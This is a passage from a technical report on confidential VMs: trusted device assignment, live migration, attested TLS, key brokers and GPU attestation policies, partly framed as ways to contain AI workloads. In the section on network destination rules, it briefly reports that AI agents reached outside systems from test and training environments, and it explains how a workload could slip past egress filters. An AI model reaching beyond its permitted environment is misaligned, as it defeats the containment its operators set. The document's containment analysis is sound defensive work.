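A reset can also lead a VM to use a device it has not approved. Cameron observed that a hypervisor could change a locked-down device only by resetting it, and that the guest would see the reset. This protects the guest if its software then inspects the device again, but many drivers recover from a reset automatically. The reset ends the device's access to private memory, but a driver could keep using the device through shared memory without checking it again. An allow-list therefore has to cover ordinary assignment as well as trusted assignment.

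A partitioned VM has a similar gap. On Intel machines, the VM's outer layer, such as a paravisor, can move a device from one inner VM to another while the device's interface keeps running. The interface does not enter the TDISP states in which the device must erase data, so the outer layer has to arrange the erasure itself.

### Failures the host can cause

The host operator can take a device away at any time or force its interface into the error state. It can also cause a failure by doing nothing. If the session between the TSM and the card uses regular "heartbeat" messages, the host has to trigger each one, and the session lapses if the host stops. Similarly, once a session key has been used too much, the TDX module won't create new SPDM messages until the host starts a key refresh.

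All the interfaces on a card share one SPDM session and one default encrypted stream. If either fails, every VM that uses the card loses its device and has to repeat the binding and inspection. Intel leaves each manufacturer to decide how a guest discovers the error.

The design cannot prevent denial of service, and no patch will change that. Asad and colleagues suggest redundancy, multiple cloud providers and service contracts as remedies, but these all cost money, and none restrains an operator that runs its own workload.

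A forced failure reveals no secrets by itself, but badly written software can handle it unsafely. A program might mistake the all-ones value from a failed register read for a real result, which breaks integrity. It might also switch to an unprotected device to keep a job going, which could break secrecy or bypass the allow-list. The safe response is to stop, but a long training job then loses whatever it has computed since its last checkpoint.

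### Sharing a device among several VMs

A tenant could exploit a bug in a shared card's DSM to read or change another VM's data. Even without a bug, one tenant may learn something about another's activity from delays, because they compete for the card's processing time and memory bandwidth.

Cameron suggested in 2023 that each virtual function could run its own attestation service for the guest to query directly. Samuel Ortiz, another developer in the discussion, objected that the function would enter the guest's address space before the guest had checked it. Cameron agreed that TDISP was more thorough, though much more complex, and thought the IOMMU might be able to block DMA until the check was over. AMD's and Intel's designs now block DMA to private memory until then, but TDISP still uses a single session for the whole card.

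The surest remedy is to give the whole card to one VM, as NVIDIA's confidential mode does with GPUs. Intel's specification also allows this, by letting a VM accept a card's physical function if the manufacturer supports it. But a VM that needs only a tenth of a GPU then occupies all of it, leaving the rest idle.

Sharing also complicates counting, because two interfaces may belong to the same card. A verifier that limits how many cards a VM can use should therefore count distinct device identities rather than interface reports. Evidence about one VM's interface also does not show who else is using the card.

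### Live migration

Cloud operators use live migration to move a running VM to another server, for example before repairing the first one. They copy the VM's memory while the VM runs, copy the pages that have changed, and then pause the VM briefly to switch over. An assigned device interferes with this process because it can change pages by DMA and holds its own data. It also has session keys tied to one physical card, and the destination server has a different card.

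On Intel machines, the host therefore has to unbind the device before moving the VM, and the guest must inspect and accept a new one afterwards. For a network card, this may briefly interrupt service. For a GPU, the guest must also copy any data the job needs off the old device before the move and onto the new one afterwards, and copying is slow in confidential mode.

Migration also weakens a device allow-list. Suppose a key holder releases a model's decryption key after checking the GPUs on the first server. The VM still has the key in memory when it arrives at the second server, where the GPUs may be different. TDISP requires the guest to approve the new devices, but it does not require anyone to consult the key holder again. Either the measured guest software has to consult the key holder, or the key holder has to refuse VMs that permit migration. Refusing them is simpler, but the operator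 then loses its easiest way to maintain its servers.

The migration software also adds risk. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review by Google and Intel during 2025. The review concentrated on live migration and partitioned VMs, the main additions since Google's review of the first TDX module. It covered TDX 1.5, but Intel planned the first production release of TDX Connect for version 2.1, so the code that joins migration to trusted devices still needs its own review.

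### Remedies and remaining gaps

| Problem | Origin | What it can break | Present remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed or malicious device firmware | Bugs, and a design that must trust the card | Secrecy and integrity | Measurements, version allow-lists and patches | Tenants usually cannot inspect the code |
| Drivers that trust device input | Implementation | Secrecy, integrity and the device allow-list | Device filters, audits and fuzzing | Large drivers that the VM needs |
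| IDE flaws of December 2025 | Errors in the standard | Integrity, and secrecy for two of the three | PCI-SIG's draft change and makers' updates | No fix in AMD's notice; status of 19 organisations unknown at disclosure |
| Traffic between devices | Design | Secrecy of unprotected ranges; the allow-list, through other links | Encrypted streams and routing through the processor | NVLink and network ports need separate evidence |
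| Cached translations | Design and implementation | Secrecy and integrity | Limits on ATS and enforced clearing of caches | Relies on the card to clear its own cache |
| Reset and reassignment | Mostly implementation | Secrecy; the allow-list, if a driver skips the new check | Erasure by the card and fresh inspection | Nobody outside the card can confirm erasure |
| Failures caused by the host | Design | Availability; more if software responds badly | Redundancy and software that stops safely | The host can always withhold a device |
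| Sharing one card | Design and implementation | Secrecy and integrity | Assigning the whole card to one VM | Idle hardware, or dependence on the card's own separation |
| Live migration | Design | Availability; the allow-list, if nobody repeats the check | Removing the device first, or forbidding migration | Keys released earlier stay in the VM's memory |

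## Restricting the network endpoints a confidential VM can reach

A confidential VM can keep its traffic secret over an untrusted network card if the programs at both ends encrypt it, for example with TLS. A malicious card then exposes little more than any router between the two servers could. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that runs each group of containers in a small confidential VM and leaves network connections outside its trust boundary, so applications have to set up their own secure channels.

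### What admitting the card adds

Admitting a network card through TDISP mainly makes networking faster, because packets no longer need a bounce buffer. It does little for secrecy, because PCI Express encryption ends at the card. Packets without network encryption still leave the server in plaintext, and the tenant now has to trust the card's firmware.

A confidential VM can get much of the speed without trusting the network card. Microsoft measured a preview feature that gives a confidential VM a virtual function of Microsoft's network card instead of an emulated card. Throughput rose to 3.2 times the emulated card's level with one thread and 1.22 times with four, and average latency fell by about 24%. With 32 threads, the confidential VM matched an ordinary VM's throughput, up from 74.1% with the emulated card. The card was presumably still untrusted, because the confidential VMs ran on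 Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and Microsoft links its TDISP support to the sixth generation.

The confidential VM lagged further behind at low thread counts, and its latency and processor time differed from the ordinary VM's even where throughput was equal. Removing the bounce buffer should reduce these differences.

### Microsoft's demonstration

Azure Boost is Microsoft's dedicated hardware and software that takes networking and storage work off the host's processor. In *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost*, Uritsky (2025) announced Azure Boost Confidential Device, a version that confidential VMs could admit through TDISP. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reported a demonstration of the device with up to 400 Gbps of network bandwidth.

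Microsoft's existing TDX confidential VMs offer 40 Gbps, but the tenfold difference does not measure the effect of TDISP. The demonstration used a newer processor, and Uritsky had already given 400 Gbps as the limit for ordinary VMs on the new generation of Azure Boost. The result suggests a confidential VM can approach the card's full speed. Microsoft did not publish the latency, the processor load or a comparison with an ordinary VM.

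It was a demonstration, and Microsoft did not say when customers could use it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel had not announced when TDX Connect, the processor's part of the arrangement, would be available.

The feature binds device configuration and access policies to the VM's launch measurement. If the binding works as described, someone who checks the measurement learns which device rules the VM started with, and a tenant who loosened the rules would get a different measurement. Microsoft says the purpose is to let only verified devices access the workload, but it does not say who writes the policies, whether they can change after launch, or whether they can list permitted destinations. The demonstration is therefore evidence for a measured device allow-list, but not for a measured list of network peers.

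The card also belongs to the cloud provider. Azure Boost acts as the server's security controller, and Uritsky includes the confidential device among the components the VM must trust. A tenant can use attestation to verify that the card is a genuine Azure Boost card with approved firmware, but Microsoft wrote that firmware, so the tenant faces the same problem as with a provider's paravisor.

### Remote direct memory access

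Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA across a network, so that one server's card can read or write another server's memory without either processor copying the data. AI developers use it to exchange data between the servers in a training cluster. A typical transfer works as follows:

1. A program on the receiving server registers a region of memory with its card, which issues an access key for the region.
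2. The program sends the region's address and access key to the other server.
3. The other server's card fetches the data from local memory and sends it with the address and key.
4. The receiving card checks that the key is valid and that the address lies within the region, then writes the data there by DMA.

This requires the card to do much more than ordinary networking does. The card tracks each connection, recovers from lost packets and controls which remote requests may reach the VM's memory. A flaw in the check in step 4 could let a remote server write outside the registered region. The first AMD and Intel designs for trusted devices give an admitted card broad access to the guest's memory, so the flaw might expose much of that memory.

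RDMA also makes encryption harder, because TLS normally encrypts data on the processor and RDMA is designed to keep the processor out of the transfer. Software could encrypt the data before the card fetches it, but that adds back processor work that RDMA was meant to avoid. To keep the full benefit, the card has to encrypt the traffic itself, so it handles plaintext and holds the keys for each peer. The tenant then relies on the card both to protect private memory and to tell one peer from another.

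Uritsky announced RDMA between Azure regions and the confidential device in the same post, but as separate features. Microsoft's account of the 2026 demonstration does not mention RDMA, so it gives no evidence that a confidential VM could use the two together.

### Where a rule on destinations can sit

An admitted card can still send packets to any address. Limiting a VM to certain peers therefore requires an outbound rule, and the rule's strength depends on where it runs.

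| Place | Who can change the rule | Who can verify it | Does it hold if the workload misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured guest image | Whoever builds the image; after launch, anyone with administrator rights in the guest, unless the image prevents it | Anyone who can inspect the image and check the launch measurement | Yes against an ordinary program, but not against one that controls the kernel |
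| Paravisor, the more privileged layer within the VM | Whoever supplies the paravisor, often the cloud provider | Anyone who can inspect the paravisor and check the launch measurement | Yes, even if the operating system is compromised, unless the system has another route out |
| Network card or data processing unit | Whoever manages the card, usually the host operator | Someone with attested evidence of the card's current rules as well as its firmware | Yes, for traffic that passes through that card |
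| Host's network | The host operator | The operator, or an inspector with access to its systems | Yes, as long as the operator keeps the rule in place |

The last column matters because in 2026 AI agents reached outside systems from test and training environments.

The rule could be a packet filter in the guest image's kernel that drops all traffic except traffic to a short list of addresses. An outside verifier can check this more easily than a rule anywhere else, provided that the list is part of the measured image rather than downloaded after boot. The image also has to stop the workload from gaining administrator rights, since an administrator could normally delete the filter.

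A paravisor can enforce the rule where the operating system cannot change it, by giving the system only a virtual network card and forwarding its packets. If the operating system is directly assigned a virtual function for speed, its packets go straight to the physical card and the paravisor cannot filter them. The designer has to accept slower networking or enforce the rule outside the VM.

Cloud providers already enforce network rules further from the VM, partly for performance. A virtual switch on the host usually checks each VM's traffic. Cisco (2024) says this limits customers with many rules, because evaluating them takes a lot of processing, and proposes moving the work to data processing units, chips designed for networking and similar tasks. Microsoft's preview also bypasses the host's virtual switch, while the adapter hardware continues to enforce network policy.

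A rule on the card or in the host's network can limit which endpoints a VM can reach even after an attacker has taken over the VM's whole operating system. But it is hard to show an outsider that the rule is there. A VM's attestation evidence does not cover the host's switches. Evidence from a card may identify its firmware but not the rules the operator has loaded, and the operator could load different ones a minute later.

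NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* reflects the usual division of responsibilities. It assigns firewall rules and allowed outbound endpoints to the platform operator and security team, and the workload's measurements and key identifiers to the model provider and software vendor. With this division, a model's owner can verify what runs in the VM but must trust what the operator says about where the VM can connect.

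An operator that wants to contain its own workload, such as a company worried that its AI agent might contact outside systems, can use an ordinary firewall, which nothing in the VM can change. A regulator who doubts the operator needs a rule that the operator cannot quietly remove, so the rule has to be inside the measured software or on a card with attested rules. Using both would cover more cases, since the firewall still works after an attack on the guest, and the measured or attested rule still works if the operator changes the firewall.

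A list of approved addresses has a further weakness when the host operator is the adversary, because the operator controls the network and can deliver a packet to any machine, whatever its address field says. A workload cooperating with the operator could address a packet to an approved peer but encrypt it for someone else. The filter in the guest would let the packet through because the address is approved, and the operator could then deliver it to that other person.

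To prevent this, the trusted layer in the VM could encrypt all outgoing traffic with keys that only approved peers hold. A misdirected packet would then be unreadable to whoever received it. This works only if the workload cannot write to shared memory without going through the trusted layer, and it does not stop a workload from signalling through the timing or size of its packets.

An approved peer can also pass data on to unapproved parties. A VM that may contact only a large public storage service could upload files to an attacker's account there, and a permitted web proxy would let the VM reach most of the internet. The list therefore has to include only peers whose behaviour someone has checked. Destination rules also do not limit how much data leaves the VM, which matters for model weights and is discussed in the section on inference.

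### Admitting a peer by evidence

In an attested connection, a confidential VM accepts a peer based on the software the peer is running. The VM requests attestation evidence from the peer while connecting, compares it with a policy and aborts the connection if the evidence does not match. The policy might be "connect only to confidential VMs running this version of our storage software", which still works when the peer moves to a new address.

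An ordinary TLS certificate establishes who a peer is but not whether its software is intact, so a compromised server can still present a valid certificate (Mihalcea, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*). Intel already uses attested TLS connections for live migration. Small confidential VMs on the source and destination servers manage the move by setting up an attested TLS connection and transferring the workload over it.

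The evidence must be bound to the same connection as the data. If a client checks only for a valid signed report containing its nonce, an attacker in the middle could forward the nonce to a genuine confidential VM and return that VM's report to the client. The report would be recent and true, but the client's connection would end at the attacker's machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore calls designs that bind only a nonce weak, and Mihalcea traces a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, to missing binding.

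### One handshake, step by step

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build this check into TLS. Suppose confidential VM A holds private data and may send it only to VM B, which runs an approved storage program.

1. A opens the connection with a ClientHello message. This contains a random number, A's half of a key exchange and a list of the kinds of evidence that A accepts.
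2. B answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number and its half of the key exchange. Both sides can now encrypt the rest of the handshake, and B states which kind of evidence it will send.
3. Both sides compute a value called the attestation binder. If H is a hash function and K is a standard function that derives a fixed-length value from its inputs, then

   base = K( zeros, "attestation base", H(ClientHello … ServerHello) )

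   binder = K( base, "attestation", H(B's public key) ).

4. B passes the binder to its protected hardware or firmware, which signs a report that covers B's measurements, the binder and B's public key.
5. B sends the report along with its ordinary certificate. It then signs the handshake with the matching private key to prove that it holds the key named in the report.
6. A compares the binder in the report with the one it computed and checks B's measurements against its policy. A can also send the evidence and the binder to an outside verifier and wait for the result.
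7. If any check fails, A sends an "attestation failed" alert and ends the connection. Otherwise the two sides finish the handshake and A starts sending data.

B can require the same of A, in which case A sends its own report with a binder based on its own public key.

The binder stops the relay described above. An attacker who sets up one connection with A and another with B gets two different binders, because both ends contribute fresh random values to each handshake. B's report therefore does not match A's connection. If the attacker instead forwards A's and B's opening messages unchanged, the binders match, but the attacker cannot read the traffic without the secret halves of the key exchange.

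The protection depends on where B's TLS software runs. The proposal allows a split version that keeps private keys in the protected environment and runs the rest of the TLS software outside it. Sheffer and colleagues warn that this version often has different security properties from one that runs entirely inside. If the outside part handles decrypted data, whoever operates that part can read the data, so a confidential VM should run all of its TLS software inside the protected environment.

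The proposal also has a faster mode, in which a verifier checks B in advance and gives it a signed result that B can present in many handshakes until it expires. The evidence behind that result may be old, however. If an outside verifier instead checks B afresh for each connection, it learns which machines are connecting and when. Mihalcea treats this as a privacy problem, but a regulator who ran the verifier might want that record.

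None of this is a standard yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) listed the July 2026 version as an individual draft, and Sheffer and colleagues say the design still needs formal validation. The IETF has set up a working group for the problem, as FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* explains. The group's participants have not agreed on when attestation should happen. The IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) compares doing it before, during or after the handshake.

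### Stolen keys and substitute endpoints

An attacker who has stolen a server's certificate key can impersonate the server and relay each request to the real one. The client gets correct answers and has no reason to suspect that someone else is reading its data. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, set out what the attacker needs. Let

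- T be the service's credential, usually the private key for its certificate;
- R be access to a running confidential VM that the client's policy accepts;
- B be a copy of the secret that the attestation evidence vouches for.

Under their assumptions, either of two combinations is enough:

T and R → the attacker can read the request

T and B → the attacker can read the request.

Many designs bind the evidence to the certificate key. T and B are then the same secret, so an attacker needs to steal only one key. If a design instead binds the evidence to a key that exists only for the current connection, stealing the certificate key does not give the attacker B.

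The combination of T and R remains. A policy that accepts any genuine confidential VM makes R easy, because an attacker can rent one and run software that reveals the requests. The policy should therefore name the software that the peer must run, and that software must not let its administrator read the traffic.

Gu, Chen and colleagues also built TLSLatch, which ties evidence to the temporary key without changing the application or its TLS software. A program in the server's VM observes the public half of the temporary key as it leaves, confirms that it came from an active connection in that VM and requests a report containing its hash. On the client, a gate lets the opening message through and holds all later packets. If the report matches the key that the client received, the gate releases the packets and stops intercepting the connection. If not, it drops them and keeps the destination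 blocked.

The gate acts as an outbound rule based on attestation evidence. The researchers designed it to protect a client's data from the wrong server, but a measured guest image could use it to restrict a workload's connections to attested peers. A workload with administrator rights could remove it, as it could any filter in the guest. TLSLatch can also check both ends when two confidential VMs connect.

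The researchers tested TLSLatch on servers with Hygon's confidential VMs, a Chinese counterpart to AMD's and Intel's, and with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. Requests of 1 KB took 56.9–65.5% less time than with an attested tunnel wrapped around ordinary TLS. Transfers of 64 MB took 43.8–82.4% less time than with the method Alibaba's confidential AI service uses, which encrypts the data a second time. These figures compare TLSLatch with other attested designs, so they don't measure its overhead relative to plain TLS.

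A faster variant checks connections in batches after they have opened. It can detect that a VM contacted the wrong peer, but by then the VM may already have sent it data, so the variant suits auditing better than restriction.

### Gateways and long connections

Large services often place a gateway in front of their servers to spread the load. If the gateway terminates the TLS connection, it can read the request, and the client has attested at most the gateway, not the confidential VM behind it. The operator can configure the gateway to forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, or the client can add a second layer of encryption that only the confidential VM can remove. Microsoft similarly notes that an AI service's gateways, logs and caches can sit outside the protected environment even when the GPU has passed attestation.

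Evidence can also become outdated during a connection. A connection may stay open for days, and a peer that passed the check could then load new software or attach a different device. Mihalcea proposes letting either side request new evidence periodically or before an important operation. More frequent checks shorten the time a change can go unnoticed, but a peer can always change just after a check. The approved software therefore has to prevent dangerous changes itself, or close its connections when one occurs.

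A group of VMs could use attested connections to form a closed network, with each member admitting only peers that enforce the same rule. The members' images cannot contain a list of their own measurements, because adding the list would change the measurements. Each image can instead contain the public key of an authority that signs the list of approved measurements separately. The authority can then admit new software without rebuilding every VM, but anyone who obtains its signing key can add a peer that passes data out of the network.

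## Turning attestation into permission

A signed report becomes permission when an outside key holder releases a secret only after the report passes a test. The secret might be the key to an encrypted disk or dataset, or a certificate that lets the VM join a closed network. A key broker is a service that makes this decision automatically.

### From evidence to a secret

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers, a common way of packaging programs, inside confidential VMs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes the three services that make up Trustee, the project's verifier and key broker. The key broker service communicates with the VMs, the attestation service checks their evidence, and a third service stores the reference values, the measurements of known good software.

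Red Hat, which distributes its own build of Trustee, explains what happens when a VM with a GPU needs a secret:

1. The VM contacts the key broker, which returns a challenge and a session identifier.
2. Software in the VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker passes the evidence to the attestation service. That service checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote service.
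4. The attestation service applies its policies, compares the results with the reference values, and issues a token with separate verdicts on the processor and the GPU.
5. The VM names the secret it wants. The broker applies another policy to the token and either releases the secret or returns an error.

The broker can encrypt the secret to a public key that the VM included in its attestation report, so that the host cannot read the secret in transit. In *CVM-Store*'s design, the VM creates a new key pair at every boot, so a rebooted VM cannot decrypt anything encrypted for its previous run and has to attest again.

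The policy in step 5 is necessary because a verification service can issue a token for a machine that shouldn't be trusted. Intel (2026) gives a sample token from its own service, Intel Trust Authority, for a VM with NVIDIA GPUs. All the GPUs pass, but the processor's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six security advisories. Intel explains that default policies generally check only that the evidence can be verified, so the customer has to write a policy to decide whether the machine is trustworthy.

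A broker can also apply a different rule to each secret. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of containers in confidential VMs, releases a key only if the container matches a signed list and that key is authorised for the VM's measurement. One VM might then receive a dataset's key but not the key that signs the results.

One party can write the policy while another runs the broker. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a model's owner sets the release conditions and a separate key-release authority applies them. The owner then depends on that authority's administrators, and NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator among the threats its design does not cover. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the broker should log the key, the request and the policy version for each decision, which would at least help an auditor find out what happened.

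### Tying the GPU to the VM

If a broker checks the VM's report and the GPU's report separately, a host operator could attach a GPU with vulnerable firmware to the VM, then send the broker's nonce to an approved GPU in another server. The approved GPU would sign a genuine, recent report. If the operator can submit this report alongside the VM's, both reports pass, and the broker releases the secret to a VM that will process it on the vulnerable GPU.

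A shared nonce does not prevent this. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the GPU signing the nonce as part of its report, but a GPU anywhere can do that. *TEE Anchor* describes a similar attack on certificates that an organisation issues for its machines. The attacker combines a genuine report from a machine it controls with the organisation's published certificates, and succeeds if the verifier does not detect that the two belong to different machines.

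To tie the reports together, the VM can include the GPUs' reports in its own. If H is a hash function, the VM could fill the free field of its report with

field = H( nonce, VM's public key, GPU report 1, …, GPU report 8 ).

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rents out strangers' servers and nests the GPU evidence in the processor's report in this way. Red Hat's token also carries the GPU evidence inside the processor's part.

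Nesting proves only that software in the VM submitted those GPU reports. The software must also check that each report comes from the GPU it shares session keys with. It can compare the certificate behind the report with the one the GPU used to set up the session. A report signed by a GPU in another server then fails, because the VM has no session with that GPU. The broker can tell from the guest's measurement whether the guest performs this check.

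If the host instead relays the entire session to an approved GPU in another building, the secret remains safe, but the session keys identify only the GPU doing the work, not its location.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead ties evidence to a machine with a secret key that two protected programs derive from the processor they share. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with the key, and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. The method does not work between a processor and a GPU, because the GPU cannot derive the processor's key.

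A verifier should not assume that all the evidence in a token comes from one machine. Intel's service collects the processor's and GPU's evidence separately, and Intel notes that the GPU's server can be "local or remote".

### Whether the VM's report lists its devices

A broker could enforce a device allow-list more easily if the processor signed a list of everything attached to the VM. The published designs do not appear to provide such a list.

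Intel's sample TDX evidence contains measurements of the guest, the TDX module's version, and flags that show whether anyone may debug or migrate the VM. It has no field for attached devices. A verifier may be able to infer from the module's version whether the machine could support trusted devices, but not whether it has any. The sample does not mention TDX Connect, so a later format could still include a device list.

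AMD keeps device evidence separate from the VM's report. The VM's report probably doesn't identify the VM's devices, since AMD uses an extra signed report to match one interface to one VM.

On both platforms a broker therefore has to collect evidence device by device, and only the measured guest can rule out extra ones.

### An example policy

Suppose a data owner will release a decryption key only to a VM that meets five conditions:

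| Condition | Evidence for the broker |
|---|---|
| The VM runs one approved guest image | The VM's launch measurement |
| It has exactly eight GPUs of one model | Eight GPU reports with the same model and eight different device identifiers, and an image that refuses any more |
| Each GPU has at least the minimum firmware version | The firmware version and measurement result for each GPU |
| All links to and between the GPUs are encrypted | The GPUs' confidential mode, and a model, driver and guest configuration that encrypt NVLink |
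| The VM connects only to named peers | A measured image that enforces the list, and a hash of the list |

The data owner could approve the guest image by its signature instead of its measurement. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a rule that accepts any container image signed with a chosen key. A supplier can then issue updates without a new policy, but the rule also accepts old images with known flaws unless something else excludes them.

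Intel's sample policies require exact versions of the driver (590.48.01) and the GPU's boot firmware. A policy could instead set a minimum version, but this requires a reliable way to order version numbers and would accept later versions that nobody has reviewed. A short list of approved versions avoids both problems but needs regular updates.

The evidence that links are encrypted is indirect. Google Cloud lets a policy require that an H100's confidential mode is on, rather than off or in developer-tools mode. Confidential mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. Intel's sample has no GPU field for NVLink encryption, so the broker has to infer it from the hardware and software versions and the measured configuration.

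#### A VM that passes

The guest sends the broker's nonce to its eight GPUs, checks that it has a session with each one, and includes their reports in its own report. The verifier finds eight different device identifiers, the right model, approved firmware and valid certificates. The guest's measurement and the hash of the peer list also match. The broker then encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it to the VM.

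Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, which is just enough. Its software collects evidence from every supported GPU it finds. The C version reports an error if even one GPU is of an unsupported type, so the guest could not accidentally omit that GPU unnoticed. A tenant could still modify the software to omit it, which is another reason to measure the guest.

#### A GPU with the wrong firmware

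One of the eight GPUs now has a different firmware version. In a similar example from Intel, two GPUs have valid certificates and correctly signed reports, but the second GPU's measurements do not match the reference values. The overall result is "false", and a separate entry for each GPU shows which one failed. In the eight-GPU case, the broker would refuse to release the key, and the operator could update or replace the faulty GPU and try again.

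If the policy is careless, the operator can simply leave out the faulty GPU's report. Intel's sample policies require every GPU in the request to pass but don't check the number of GPUs, so seven good reports would be enough. The policy therefore has to require eight reports with eight different identifiers, so that nobody can submit the same GPU twice.

#### A ninth GPU after launch

The VM passes attestation with eight GPUs at 10:00 and receives the key. At 10:30 the host offers it a ninth. NVIDIA's published confidential configurations have at most eight GPUs, so this exact case is hypothetical, but the host could also add a network card or replace one of the original GPUs.

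The 10:00 reports are unchanged and were true when the hardware signed them, and the VM still has the key in memory. Intel's sample token expires after 300 seconds, which limits how long someone can use it to request secrets but does not revoke a secret already released. If the guest accepts the ninth GPU, it can decrypt the data and process it on that GPU without contacting the broker.

### Keeping approval up to date

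The data owner has three main remedies, which work at different times.

| Remedy | Effect on the ninth GPU | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixed in the measured image | The guest refuses it | Anyone who takes over the code that applies the rule can accept it |
| Repeated attestation | The verifier finds it at the next check | The VM can use it until then |
| Short-lived keys | The VM stops receiving new keys after it fails a check | The VM can keep using anything it has already decrypted |

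#### A rule in the image

Of the three, only a rule in the image can stop the ninth GPU before it receives any data. After the first eight GPUs pass, the guest refuses to start a session with any other GPU. If one of the eight disappears and returns, the guest checks that GPU's identity again before using it.

NVIDIA's attestation software can apply such a rule inside the guest. The sample in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* passes only if every device is a GPU and all the measurements match. It would accept a ninth GPU with approved firmware, so an image builder would have to add a limit on the number of GPUs or a list of their identifiers.

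Linux does not yet supply the rule for TDISP devices. *PCI/TSM* describes a relying party that will authorise a device after checking its measurements and the state of the VM, but the patch that adds the lock, accept and unlock steps includes "only the mechanism" and leaves the accept policy to later work. Until that policy exists, the image builder has to supply the check, which must run before the driver loads because the patch does not accept a device that already has a driver attached. The rule also has to cover devices that the host assigns in the ordinary way.

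#### Repeated attestation

Patidar and colleagues use repeated attestation because they assume the server's owner may be malicious. Their system first builds an encrypted disk image for each VM, calculates the measurement the VM should produce, and stores the disk's key with a broker. At boot, a small program requests attestation and unlocks the disk only if the broker releases the key.

An outside validator sends the VM a new nonce about every 72 minutes. The VM collects fresh evidence from its GPUs and nests it in a new report. If any check fails, the system marks the server as offline and moves its work to other servers.

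A device added just after one check could therefore run for about 72 minutes before the next, and the host could remove it in time to pass that check. The guest could record every device it accepts in one of TDX's runtime measurement registers, which software can add to but not erase while the VM runs. The next report would then show that a ninth GPU had been present.

Moving new work elsewhere does not erase secrets that the VM already has. The measured guest would have to delete them when a check fails or does not arrive on time. Without that deadline, the host could avoid a failed check by blocking the connection to the validator.

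The system also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. If the address changes, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible and the owner must request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a VM to another site, but an owner who controls the original connection could forward traffic from a machine elsewhere. Patidar and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the system and for Intel, say it is in production but report no tests against such attacks.

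#### Short-lived keys

The broker can limit what a VM gains from one approval by giving it a key for only a small part of the work. It might encrypt each hour's data with a different key and require new evidence before releasing the next key. If the guest accepts a ninth GPU at 10:30, it can finish processing that hour's data but fails the check at 11:00.

This works well when new data keeps arriving. It works less well for a model that the VM decrypts once and keeps in GPU memory, because the model stays there after the key expires. The measured guest would have to stop and erase the model when the approval expires, and it would need a clock that the host cannot slow down.

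Frequent renewal also makes the broker a point of failure. Intel's service returns no token if NVIDIA's remote verifier is unavailable, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel offers a local verifier for GPU evidence, which still relies on NVIDIA's service for reference values and certificate status. Renewing keys every five minutes gives a data owner a tighter restriction than renewing them daily, but a short outage may then cause a long job to fail.

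For the example policy, the rule in the image should be the main control. Repeated attestation can catch problems that appear after launch, such as newly discovered firmware flaws, and short-lived keys can limit the damage if the guest fails.

### Commitment manifests

A measurement identifies the software that started, but not necessarily what its users will later ask it to do. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) address this with a "commitment manifest", a document in which several parties agree on what a shared VM may do. It lists the participants, the programs and data each will supply, which programs may read which data, and who receives the results.

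The VM makes the manifest binding as follows:

1. One participant sends the agreed manifest to a trusted program inside the VM. The program locks it and rejects any later manifest until someone resets the VM.
2. The program generates a signing key pair. When another participant requests evidence, it fills the 64-byte field of the AMD report with the SHA-256 hash of the nonce followed by the SHA-256 hash of its public key.
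3. It signs the manifest with the matching private key and returns the manifest with the report.
4. The participant checks the hardware report, the software measurement and the signature, then sends its code or data only if the manifest is the one it agreed to.

The manifest does not cover GPUs or network cards, but a device allow-list could use the same method. Before releasing a key, the data owner would see a signed commitment to eight particular GPUs, and the trusted program would refuse any others.

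The lock is only as reliable as the program that enforces it. The prototype does not verify participants' identities cryptographically or encrypt their connections, although Thijsman and colleagues say a production version should use encrypted and authenticated connections. The prototype runs each participant's code in a WebAssembly sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates it. The sandbox's effect on running time ranged from negligible to roughly doubling it, depending mainly on how the code accessed memory.

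A locked manifest also prevents useful changes. If one of the eight GPUs failed, the operator could not add a replacement without resetting the VM and asking every participant to check it again. According to Thijsman and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms instead lets participants change the rules by agreement or an administrative vote. This makes maintenance easier, but participants' data may then be subject to rules that did not exist when they sent it.

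### Approving a model or an individual GPU

The example policy accepts any eight GPUs of the right model. Intel's GPU evidence contains a model name and a unique device identifier, so the data owner could instead approve eight individual GPUs.

Approving GPUs by model suits a cloud provider that moves jobs between servers and replaces broken hardware. *C8s* goes further by tying each secret to the software's measurement, whichever server runs it. However, a rule based only on the model also accepts a GPU that was stolen or illegally exported.

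Approving GPUs by individual identity can exclude those GPUs, provided someone keeps an accurate register. They must update it whenever a GPU is replaced, and the VM can run only where enough registered GPUs are free. The register also shows who owns each GPU, which an operator may want to keep confidential. It shows where a GPU is only if the record of where the owner installed it is still correct.

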